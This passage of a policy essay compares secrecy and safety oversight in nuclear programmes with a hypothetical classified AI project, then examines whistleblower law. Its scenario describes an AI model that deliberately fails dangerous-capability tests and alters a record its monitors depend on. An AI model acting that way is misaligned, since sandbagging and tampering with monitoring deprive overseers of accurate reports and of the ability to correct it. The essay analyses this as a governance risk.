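That same month the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set better rules for future experiments. Doctors had to expect some benefit to the patient and record that the patient understood and agreed. None of the 17 plutonium injections up to then had met these rules. The commission would declassify only experiments that had followed them, so the new standard became a reason to keep the earlier injections secret. Many workplaces used plutonium safety procedures that drew on data from a fuller report on the injections, but the public could not get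 that report until 1971.

In September 1947 the commission's acting medical adviser, Albert Holland, proposed going further and classifying reports on the medical aspects of accidental chain reactions, along with any document containing information about known public health hazards. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments also found that in 1949 public relations and insurance staff were still reviewing medical research before its release. Workers at other plants might have needed such reports.

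The practice later improved. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*, agencies have rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people since about 1950. A 1951 presidential order limited classification to matters of national security. But officials continued to keep some embarrassing facts from the public informally, and as late as the early 1970s they reportedly cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the injections.

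Because the experiments were secret, patients and their families did not know about them and could not sue, and outside doctors could not object. If an AI project were classified, its managers could similarly use security rules to hide an accident that had nothing to do with national security. The experiments were not engineering accidents, however, and the committee did not claim that secrecy had caused them.

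### Sixteen years to remove a suspect missile

The longest safety dispute in the American weapons programme was about whether a fire or plane crash could set off a nuclear bomb. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding at full force. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons also crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. In both accidents the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

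Weapon designers had often promised that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion was below one in a million. William Stevens, who became the first head of the nuclear weapon safety department at Sandia National Laboratories, noticed that they had not specified what the figure applied to. If it applied to each bomb, and the country had 10,000 bombs, the chance that at least one would explode was about 1 in 100.

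In 1968 the Defense Department set clearer limits on the chance of a weapon exploding accidentally. The limit for each weapon was one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash.

The accident record could not show that old weapons met this standard. By then, according to Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013), 23 weapons had been directly in fires without a nuclear explosion. If each fire had a 12% chance of causing one, the chance of getting through all 23 safely would still have been about 5% (0.88²³). A risk more than 100,000 times the permitted limit could therefore have produced the same record. Testing the limit directly would have taken about three million accidents.

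Sandia's engineers tried to make bombs that would fail safely in any fire. By 1972 they had developed a system that placed two switches, called strong links, between the detonators and any source of electricity. One switch closed only after receiving a special code, and the other only after sensing the motion of a real flight. A third part, the weak link, broke when it got too hot, so the bomb could no longer go off. Laboratories also developed an explosive that was much less likely to detonate in a crash.

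Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and read through the accident reports. He later recalled that he had not known about many of the accidents because he had no access to the information. The reports alarmed him, and he began a campaign to fix or retire the older weapons.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 1974 | Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, brief Sandia's other managers, who are indifferent or opposed |
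| April 1974 | They brief Major General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission |
| Autumn 1974 | Fowler puts their concerns in a letter to Graves |
| 1975 | Sandia begins showing officials circuit boards that fire has made unsafe |
| 1977 | The first bomb with the new electrical system enters service |
| 1984 | The government begins modifying older weapons |
| 1985 | A presidential task group under William Clark criticises the delay |
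| 1988 | A panel under Gordon Moe says attention to safety has waned |
| 1989 | Peurifoy briefs Senator John Glenn, who alerts the energy secretary |
| June 1990 | After articles in the Washington Post, the defence secretary takes the SRAM-A, a short-range missile, off alert bombers |
| December 1990 | Drell's panel reports to Congress |

*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history, gives the same dates for Fowler's letter and the two panels that followed Clark's. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reprints the letter, whose subject line refers to the safety of aircraft weapons "now in stockpile". Once these worries were in writing, officials could no longer claim that they had not been told.

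The Drell panel's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990) found that known, serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade. It quotes the Clark group's distress that engineers had identified solutions in 1973 but nobody had begun modifying weapons until 1984.

Most of the reasons for the delay are common in large organisations. The armed forces wanted powerful, light weapons that were always ready, but the safer explosive had only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a weapon needed more of it. Improvements to old weapons competed for money with new weapons, and officials kept expecting the new ones to replace the old. The service that would use a weapon always supplied the chairman of the group that reviewed its safety, and most of the group's members usually reported to that service. Some Sandia managers feared that asking for repairs would suggest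 that the laboratory had made mistakes.

Safety devices could also cause problems. In the 1960s, a device meant to protect a submarine warhead worked so badly that the Navy lost confidence in the weapon and had to replace its warheads. Officers therefore had some reason to ask for proof before they changed thousands of weapons.

Secrecy made the delay easier to sustain. It kept accident reports from people who designed the weapons, and it left Peurifoy arguing mainly to the officials who had already decided to wait. According to a tribute to him published by Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), getting rid of the last weapons he considered unsafe took briefings for more than 5,000 people, two high-level scientific reviews and a journalist's exposé. The missile came off alert soon after the newspaper articles, but Moe and Glenn had also been pressing the government, so it is impossible to say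 how much longer it would have stayed on alert without the articles.

The House Armed Services Committee report also gives the programme considerable credit. No American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident, none had scattered plutonium since 1968, and the government had dealt quickly with a safety problem in its nuclear artillery shells. The programme could act fast, but how fast depended on which weapon had the problem and who raised it.

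Drell's panel wanted the government to rely less on one persistent engineer. It recommended that independent "red teams" look for faults in every weapon, with no members from the team that had developed it. If they could not settle a disagreement with the designers, they could take it to the secretaries of defence and energy. The panel also wanted whoever said a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof, and a lack of evidence that it was dangerous would not be enough. All of this could be done in secret, and the panel itself discussed particular weapons in a classified section.

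### Why near misses disappear

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, looks for a more general explanation by comparing two schools of thought about dangerous technology. One holds that organisations can be extremely reliable if their leaders value safety, add backup systems, train people well and learn from mistakes. The other, founded by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in any system that is complex and leaves little time to correct an error.

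Sagan expected America's nuclear forces to fit the optimistic view because they had avoided disaster for decades. But he found many more near misses in declassified records than he had expected. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. In fact, someone had been running a test tape simulating such an attack just as a satellite appeared over the horizon.

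Backup systems sometimes added to the danger. The bomber that crashed near Thule was monitoring an American early-warning radar station so that commanders would know if the Soviet Union attacked it. If one of the plane's bombs had exploded, the blast could have destroyed the station and looked exactly like a Soviet attack.

Sagan gives several reasons why organisations fail to learn from such events. A near miss may show that the safeguards almost failed or that they worked, and leaders prefer the second interpretation because the first would damage their reputation or budget. Operators who expect punishment may not report what happened, and secrecy prevents one unit's lesson from reaching another.

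Only the last of these depends on classification, and a private company could suffer from all the others. Secrecy still makes them harder to correct, because nobody outside can challenge the flattering interpretation. Sagan's evidence that officers learned too little from near misses is much stronger than his evidence about how likely a disaster was. None of the near misses led to a nuclear explosion or a war, so his critics can reply that the safeguards were perhaps good enough. A collection of near misses can't settle that question, because it doesn't show how many a safe system would have had.

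American aviation has one way of getting more honest reports. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot has filed a report. A secret programme could set up a similar arrangement with a cleared office outside the chain of command.

### The Navy's reactors

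The US Navy's reactor programme is the best support for the argument that military discipline could make AI development more careful. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. The Navy has since accumulated more than 7,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident, by its own definition. It designed these reactors in secret and put them on warships with crews often in their early twenties.

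Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme for more than 30 years and gave it an unusual structure, in which a single office, Naval Reactors, is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, including training its crew. Its director holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department and, under a 1982 order, normally serves for eight years. That is long enough for directors to face the consequences of their own bad decisions, and it makes it harder for admirals who want faster results to wait for a more compliant successor.

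The office also has its own technical experts, and its own staff in the shipyards who report to headquarters instead of to the yard's managers and can stop work they consider unsafe. A captain commands the ship but cannot change the reactor's operating rules to suit a mission. Someone other than the officer who wants the submarine at sea therefore decides whether its reactor is fit to run.

Rickover interviewed prospective officers himself. He wanted operators to understand the reactor as well as its procedures, and Feynman had argued for much the same at Oak Ridge. Outside examiners regularly board the ships to test the crews, and in 2007 they found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks on the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records.

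The programme also had some scrutiny from outside the Navy. Civilian nuclear safety experts reviewed its designs, and Congress's auditors examined its laboratories in 1991 and reported no significant deficiencies.

The record has some weaknesses as evidence. The Navy defines what counts as a reactor accident, and outsiders have limited means of checking. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a seawater leak led its reactor to shut down automatically. No reactor damage harmed anyone, but the crew could not restart the reactor fast enough to drive the submarine to the surface. A safety rule that protected the reactor had contributed to the loss of the ship, and Naval Reactors later made restarts quicker.

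Military control did not guarantee the same results elsewhere. In January 1961 a small reactor that the US Army was developing exploded in Idaho and killed its three operators. Six months later a reactor on the Soviet submarine *K-19* lost its cooling, and eight men died of radiation exposure within weeks. The Soviet Navy was at least as secretive as the American one and had several other serious reactor accidents, so secrecy and military control are poor explanations for Rickover's success.

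The Navy wanted most of the same things as the safety staff in his programme, because a submarine with an unreliable reactor was of little use in a war. The bomb engineers lacked this advantage, because the safer bombs were heavier or harder to use quickly and their users saw safety as a drawback.

### An outside board with clearances

By the 1980s the factories that made American nuclear weapons were in poor condition, and the Energy Department ran them and regulated itself. Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, says Congress created the board in 1988 because of growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. The board gives the energy secretary independent advice on safety. Congress left the Navy's reactors out of the board's remit.

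The president appoints the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. Its technical staff have security clearances and can visit secret factories, read classified documents and question engineers. The board publishes what it can in unclassified letters and reports, so newspapers, local residents and Congress learn about problems they could not have found themselves. Outside scrutiny can therefore coexist with state secrecy, provided that some outsiders are allowed in and can speak afterwards.

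The board cannot give orders. The Energy Department may ignore the board's recommendations but has to respond in public, according to the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor. This gives the board influence as long as officials find a public refusal embarrassing.

Its recent history shows how a government can weaken such a body without abolishing it. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the board fell to two members in January 2025 and lost its quorum, the minimum of three it needs for formal decisions. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that one of the two left that October. That left only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027.

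The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum the board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations. It could still give advice, but the department would not have to respond. The staff kept working. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) mentions a report that October on the plutonium factory at Los Alamos.

In January 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the energy secretary had not formally denied it any information, but that the Department of Energy was slow to answer some requests. By spring, some officials were citing the board's lack of a quorum as their reason for not responding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied that the law still required them to cooperate, and complained that the department was widely revising its nuclear safety standards without giving it a way to oversee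 the changes.

A similar board for a secret AI project would face the same risk. A president who disliked its reports could weaken it without dismissing anyone, by leaving seats empty as members' terms ended.

### Objecting from inside

Scientists in the Manhattan Project could argue freely about physics. When Niels Bohr visited Los Alamos, he asked to discuss his ideas with the young Richard Feynman before meeting the senior scientists, because Feynman was the only one who would tell him when an idea was crazy. The censorship rules also let staff criticise the management and complain to their senators in letters, as long as they did not describe the work.

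Arguing about what the government should do with the bomb was harder. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller consulted Oppenheimer and decided not to circulate the petition.

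Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as his superiors wished. It reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, on about 25 July. Groves had distrusted Szilard for years and had ordered agents to follow him. He kept the petition until 1 August, then passed it to the office of the secretary of war. Truman was abroad and never saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, the Army classified it.

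Truman might well have ignored the petition. His advisers had already considered demonstrating the bomb on an uninhabited place, and a panel of scientists that included Oppenheimer had advised against it in June. The petition also raised moral and diplomatic objections, not a technical danger. But the episode shows how easily an official in a secret project can defeat an objection without answering it, since Groves only had to delay the petition.

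In 1949 Oppenheimer led a committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and its charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A security board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one in June 1954.

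There were other grounds for suspicion. Oppenheimer had befriended many communists, and during the war had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. The commission's majority based its decision on his character and associations, not his advice about the hydrogen bomb. But the FBI had secretly recorded his conversations with his lawyers, and the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had long wanted him out. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair.

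No one can measure how many scientists kept quiet afterwards. But any adviser with a security clearance could see that losing a policy argument might lead to an investigation of their past, and that an official could end their career without having to prove a crime.

Peurifoy had an easier time. Sandia promoted him to vice president in 1983, nine years into his campaign, although he reportedly received a poor performance rating in 1989. His demands concerned weapon design and went through official channels, so his superiors could ignore him without treating him as disloyal. He later regretted not being braver.

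Objections to an AI project might look more like Oppenheimer's than Peurifoy's. An engineer could present a better test as a technical improvement, but one who argued that the project should stop because nobody knew how to control the next model would be challenging the government's whole policy.

### Sharing an idea with Moscow

Despite the secrecy of its nuclear programmes, the United States helped its main enemy, the Soviet Union, to avoid an accident. In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. The military initially resisted them, arguing that no device could increase both safety and readiness.

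The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, a senior Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, gave a public speech describing American precautions against accidental war and encouraging Soviet leaders to take similar ones. In 1971 the two countries formally agreed to maintain their safeguards and to warn each other about accidents that might start a war.

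This exchange was possible partly because the idea was simple. Soviet engineers could invent their own lock once they knew one was useful, so the Americans did not have to explain how theirs worked. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that more complicated safety technology is harder to share, because experts have to work closely together and may give away other secrets. In the 1990s China showed interest in American help with weapon locks, but the Clinton administration declined to provide it.

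Some AI safety ideas would be easy to share in this way. A laboratory could tell a rival that a certain kind of training tends to make models deceptive, without revealing its code. Showing the rival how to detect the deception might be more like the help the Clinton administration refused, since it could require access to the model. Before a government could share any such idea, it would have to learn of it from engineers it had forbidden to talk to foreigners.

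### Why some programmes did better

These cases are too few and too different to prove what makes a secret programme safe. But the programmes with better records shared some features that those with worse records lacked. The table compares them with today's frontier AI projects.

| Feature | Where it was present | Where it was missing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers understand how the danger arises | Navy reactors; Oak Ridge after Feynman's visit | Oak Ridge before it | Only partly, because no theory predicts what goals a model will acquire |
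| Safety staff do not answer to whoever wants the product | Navy reactors | Weapon reviews led by the service using the weapon | Mostly missing, because safety staff and sales staff answer to the same executives |
| A project must show that it is safe before going ahead | Navy reactors | Older nuclear weapons before 1990 | Not yet possible for much more advanced models |
| The user gains from greater safety | Navy reactors | Bombs with safer but weaker explosives | True of some faults but not others |
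| Outsiders can see secret work and publish findings | Weapons factories after 1988 | The plutonium injections | Depends largely on what companies allow |

A government that took over an AI project could provide some of these features fairly quickly by giving an independent technical office the power to stop training, appointing its director for eight years, and creating a board with cleared staff. This would probably be better than a company whose chief executive can overrule everyone. Military command and classification alone would not provide any of these features, as the older bombs and the Army's reactor showed.

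Other features of Rickover's programme are harder to create by order. His engineers worked with well-understood physics and had plenty of practice with small faults. AI developers have no comparably well-understood science, as Kokotajlo points out, and a classified project would get less practice with small faults because it would have fewer outside users. If its staff had never seen a capable model hide its aims, they would know as little about the true risk as the Air Force knew from its 23 fires.

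The incentives are also less favourable than the Navy's. A general would want to fix an AI that gives wrong answers, because it is a bad weapon. But if an AI performed perfectly while hiding its aims, it would look like an excellent weapon, and its users would have no immediate reason to want a long investigation.

A threat of sabotage would put the most pressure on the rule that a project must show it is safe before going ahead. Rickover was also racing the Soviet Union, and he still held back his reactors until he was satisfied. But a delay might mean the Navy lost a few months at sea from one vessel, while the rest of the fleet could still sail. A government whose only AI project was under threat would have no other project to rely on during a delay.

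## What the law changes for whistleblowers and researchers once work is classified

Bob Peurifoy spent years warning officials with security clearances about unsafe bombs, and could lawfully tell few other people. A safety researcher at a private AI company has more choices today. Following one researcher before and after the government classifies the company's work helps show how many of those choices would remain.

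Suppose the researcher is testing a new model before its release at a large Californian company. Some tests check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Judging by the logs, the model appears to recognise these tests and deliberately fail them, so that it looks less dangerous than it is. During ordinary work inside the company, it has also altered a record that its monitors rely on. The researcher writes a memo recommending a delay, but two managers read it and keep the release date.

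### Reporting the model under Californian law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The state's older law protected employees who reported a legal violation but not those who reported a danger, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That was a serious gap for AI researchers, because training a model that hides its abilities is not generally illegal.

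Only a "covered employee" gets the new protection for reporting a danger. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer on the data team who saw the same logs might not. Contractors and the staff of outside evaluators do not qualify, even though companies often hire contractors to test their models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility.

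The danger must also be very large. The researcher needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also help create a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. Faked test results are good evidence that a model might evade control, but they don't show how many people it would hurt. The Institute for Law & AI worries that researchers who can't estimate the harm will stay quiet.

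The researcher may find it easier to report that the company has broken SB 53 itself, which any employee can do. Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Deception by a model counts as an incident if it undermines the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk, but not if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The altered record is therefore a better basis for a complaint than the faked tests. A large developer also breaks the law if it publishes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, so the researcher would have a strong case if the company announced that the model had tested as safe.

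The researcher can take the complaint to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. A large company must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share the complaints with its officers and directors every quarter.

If the company fires the researcher, the law, as published on FindLaw, gives the researcher a good chance in court. The researcher must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have fired the researcher anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy during the case, and in deciding whether to do so must consider whether the firing would frighten other employees into silence. The state's own penalty is much weaker, at no more than $10,000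 per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, takes in about every ten minutes.

None of this guarantees that anyone will stop the release. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken, and that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

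### The federal bill

Congress has considered broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered an amendment to add nearly the same text to the annual defence bill. It was still a proposal in August, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to strengthen and pass it.

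The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would cover current employees, former employees and independent contractors. The researcher could go to any member of Congress, and a company could not use a confidentiality agreement to punish the disclosure. If the company fired the researcher for the disclosure, it might have to offer the job back and pay double the lost wages.

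Confidentiality agreements are an obstacle to whistleblowing. Sayidali and colleagues recount that when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. The law offered him little help, but OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the dispute.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill of the same name but finds several gaps. The bill covers a danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it, a phrase nobody has defined. The two managers could commission a brief review of the memo and call that a response. The bill also leaves out researchers at independent evaluators, who don't work for the AI company or its contractors in the usual sense. Employees who need a work visa would have no specific protection against threats to their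 immigration status.

### The same company with a secret contract

Suppose the company agrees to develop its next model for the National Security Agency, and the agency classifies the model's abilities and faults. The researcher is an American citizen and gets a clearance. The new model behaves like the old one, and the managers again do nothing.

SB 53 now helps the researcher much less. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the company could argue that this exclusion covers its work for the agency. A court might disagree, but the researcher could not safely take the question to the California Attorney General, whose staff would normally lack the clearance to hear the details. A lawyer would also need a clearance before reading the memo.

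The researcher could instead go to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency and reports to Congress. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) sets out the procedure for intelligence staff and contractors. The inspector general normally has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible. If it is, the agency head has another seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

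If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the researcher may still take it directly to the committees, but must first notify the head of the agency through the inspector general and follow the agency's directions for protecting secrets. The researcher may also tell a committee member that a complaint exists and when it was filed, which makes it harder for officials to suppress it unnoticed.

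The complaint has to raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious problem in an intelligence activity. A "difference of opinion concerning public policy matters" does not count. A model that falsifies its test results would probably qualify. But the managers might call the dispute a disagreement about how much risk to accept, and the researcher's demand to delay the model would make that more believable. The safest complaint would therefore focus on the false results and the altered record, and say little about whether the government should be building such models.

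These channels have one advantage over California's, which is that the head of the agency could order the project to stop. It isn't clear that any Californian official could. However, the inspector general might have no one who understands how a model could fake a test, and could not simply call a university to ask. The project's managers would have the most expertise, but the complaint is about them.

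Congress's intelligence committees have a similar problem, and as the law stands the researcher could not take the classified memo straight to a committee that specialises in science. *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, from the campaign group POGO, proposes letting intelligence whistleblowers go directly to any committee responsible for the subject.

### Protection from reprisals

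Intelligence contractors have had specific legal protection from reprisals only since January 2018. DeVine notes that Edward Snowden, a contractor who leaked NSA documents to journalists in 2013, claimed that official channels did not protect contractors. Contractors could file complaints at the time, but Congress had given them no specific protection from punishment for doing so.

Under the current law, which FindLaw reproduces, the company may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish the researcher for a lawful disclosure to an inspector general, a supervisor or an intelligence committee. The researcher can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without having to predict 50 deaths, so on this point the law protects a researcher on classified work better than California's does.

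Enforcement is worse, because the law leaves it to the president, who may be the person most committed to the project. If an inspector general finds a reprisal and recommends a remedy, the head of the agency must consider the recommendation but can reject it. The researcher can then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the agency can reject the panel's recommendation too.

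The law bars the company from punishing the researcher at an agency official's request, unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" within the official's authority. If the agency orders the researcher off the contract, the company may therefore be able to comply legally, although the official who gave the order might have broken the law.

In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors when a federal employee orders a reprisal. The bill, printed in the Congressional Record as *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026), would amend the separate law for defence contractors. The Senate's vote alone does not make the bill law.

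Because of that separate law, the researcher's protection depends on which agency is the customer. If the company built the same secret model for an ordinary part of the Defense Department, the researcher could eventually take a reprisal claim to federal court. That right to sue does not cover disclosures about an intelligence agency's activities. A government that takes over an AI project could therefore weaken protection for the project's employees just by having an intelligence agency sign the contract.

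### Losing a clearance

The agency can get rid of the researcher more simply by suspending or revoking their clearance. The company would then have to take the researcher off the classified model, and might have no other work to offer.

Courts rarely review such decisions on their merits. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which the Supreme Court decided 5–3 in 1988. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. A board that hears federal employees' appeals wanted to examine whether the refusal was justified. The Court ruled that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but could not review its judgement about whether Egan was a security risk.

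The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that deciding whom to trust with secrets requires a prediction, which officials are better placed to make than judges. Deferring to officials is sensible if an agency suspects a spy, because waiting for proof could be disastrous. But officials annoyed by a complaint can also cite some other worry, such as foreign friends or careless handling of a document, and expect no judge to ask whether the worry was serious.

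In 2014, Congress banned revoking clearances in retaliation, and it later extended similar protection to intelligence contractors. The researcher could appeal inside the government within 90 days. But DeVine explains that the 2014 law doesn't allow court review or private lawsuits. The agency also need only show that it would more likely than not have taken the same action without the complaint, which is a lower standard of proof than a Californian company has to meet.

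Despite *Egan*, judges have heard some constitutional challenges to agencies' clearance decisions. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked President Trump's revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence whistleblowers. But few engineers would count on winning such a case. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps sensitive evidence out of court and can end a lawsuit.

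Losing a clearance could make it harder for a researcher to work for other employers, since anyone who applies for a new clearance has to disclose the earlier revocation. Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing showed how an agency could use the clearance system against someone whose advice it disliked. If most leading AI work were classified, losing a clearance could end a researcher's career.

### Writing a paper or telling a reporter

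In the private case, the researcher might want to publish a paper on how the model fooled its tests. The company could refuse permission and sue if the researcher published anyway. But it might agree to a version that left out the training methods, since AI companies do publish some unflattering findings about their models.

After classification, the researcher also needs the government's permission to publish. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a lifelong agreement to submit related writing for review. The standard agreement gives the agency 30 working days to respond, though disputes can last much longer. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up all his earnings from a book he had not submitted, even though the government had not claimed that it contained any secrets.

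Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information. President Obama's 2009 order on classification also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal an error or avoid embarrassment, and it lets cleared employees challenge classifications they think are wrong. Those rules would have helped against the officials who hid the plutonium injections because they feared lawsuits.

They would help less with a deceptive AI, because officials could have an honest reason for secrecy. If a certain pattern of words makes the model ignore its instructions, a safety researcher will want to warn other developers about the fault, while a security officer will worry that a foreign state could use it to sabotage the model. Both are right, and the security officer's case for keeping the fault secret gets stronger as the threat of sabotage grows.

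SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press, so a private researcher who talked to a journalist could lose their job and be sued. A cleared researcher who disclosed national defence information without permission could face up to ten years in prison on each count under the Espionage Act of 1917. Courts have not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, was sentenced to five years and three months in 2018 for sending a journalist one secret report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems.

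The researcher could still talk about AI deception in general, and might be able to describe a similar fault in a public model. But a reporter would be much less interested in a general warning, and the managers could truthfully answer that the researcher had produced no evidence about their model.

### Who else could look at the model

Before classification, the researcher could ask the managers to bring in an outside expert, who would sign a confidentiality agreement and perhaps start work the same week. Afterwards, the expert would have to hold a clearance and have a specific need to see the results. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A sponsor in the government or a cleared company has to request it, and in this case the request would have to come from the project that the expert was going to criticise.

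Getting a Top Secret clearance typically took about eight months in 2024 and 2025. An agency can grant temporary access sooner, and some experts already hold clearances because they advise the government or work at a national laboratory. If a model is due for use in three weeks, those people are the only realistic reviewers. A careful project would therefore arrange clearances for its critics before it needed their review.

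Foreign nationals are in a much worse position because the government normally grants clearances only to American citizens. An agency with a compelling need for a non-citizen's special expertise can give that person limited access to a particular project, but not to information that the United States would withhold from their country. Defence rules also cap this access at the Secret level. A British expert might therefore see part of a joint project, while a Chinese expert on AI deception would almost certainly see nothing, even after working at the company for years. Export controls can exclude foreign staff even when the work is not classified, as the order on Anthropic's models did in June 2026.

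The foreign colleagues who helped build the first model would also have to leave the team working on the second. The researcher could not describe the second model's odd behaviour to them, so they could not say whether it resembled something they had seen before. The same kind of ignorance endangered the workers at Oak Ridge, although here some of the people with the missing knowledge might be in the same building.

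People outside the classified project can still study AI. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a university group that finds the same kind of deception in a published model may still write about it. The 2009 order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. The danger is that the published models might be a year or two behind the secret one, in which case outside researchers would know little about the model that mattered most.

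### One complaint that reached Congress and one that stalled

Defenders of secret channels can point to a case in which one worked even though the complaint was about the president. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden and his son. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent within the required 14 days.

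The acting director of national intelligence then withheld the complaint. White House lawyers told him that executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications confidential, covered much of it. The Justice Department added that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president was not a member of the intelligence community. Atkinson told the committees that the complaint existed, and they received it on 25 September, after the White House released a record of the telephone call. The House later impeached the president. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

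The channel worked because one official was willing to resist his superiors. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. Six years later, the ODNI news release *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) accused him of abusing the process and relying on second-hand testimony. The release is highly partisan, and even if its criticisms were fair, Atkinson's job as inspector general was to decide whether the complaint looked credible, not to prove it. Officials who read the release could still conclude that forwarding a complaint might damage their reputations years later.

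In May 2025 someone filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. Congressional leaders did not see it until 2 February 2026. Klepper (2026), in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*, reported that her office denied holding it up and said it had not been found credible, which matters because the 21-day timetable for forwarding complaints applies to credible ones.

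The director still had a duty to tell the complainant how to approach the committees securely. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees said she had not done so by 24 February. They had seen only a heavily redacted version of the complaint, and officials had cited executive privilege in refusing to show them the underlying intelligence report. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard's hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* argues that the complaint reached Congress only because newspapers wrote about it. If so, the secret channel depended on the press coverage it is supposed to make unnecessary.

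Both complaints accused very senior people, so an AI researcher who reported two middle managers might meet less resistance. But if the president had promised to have the model ready before China's, the researcher's complaint would threaten powerful people even if it never mentioned them.

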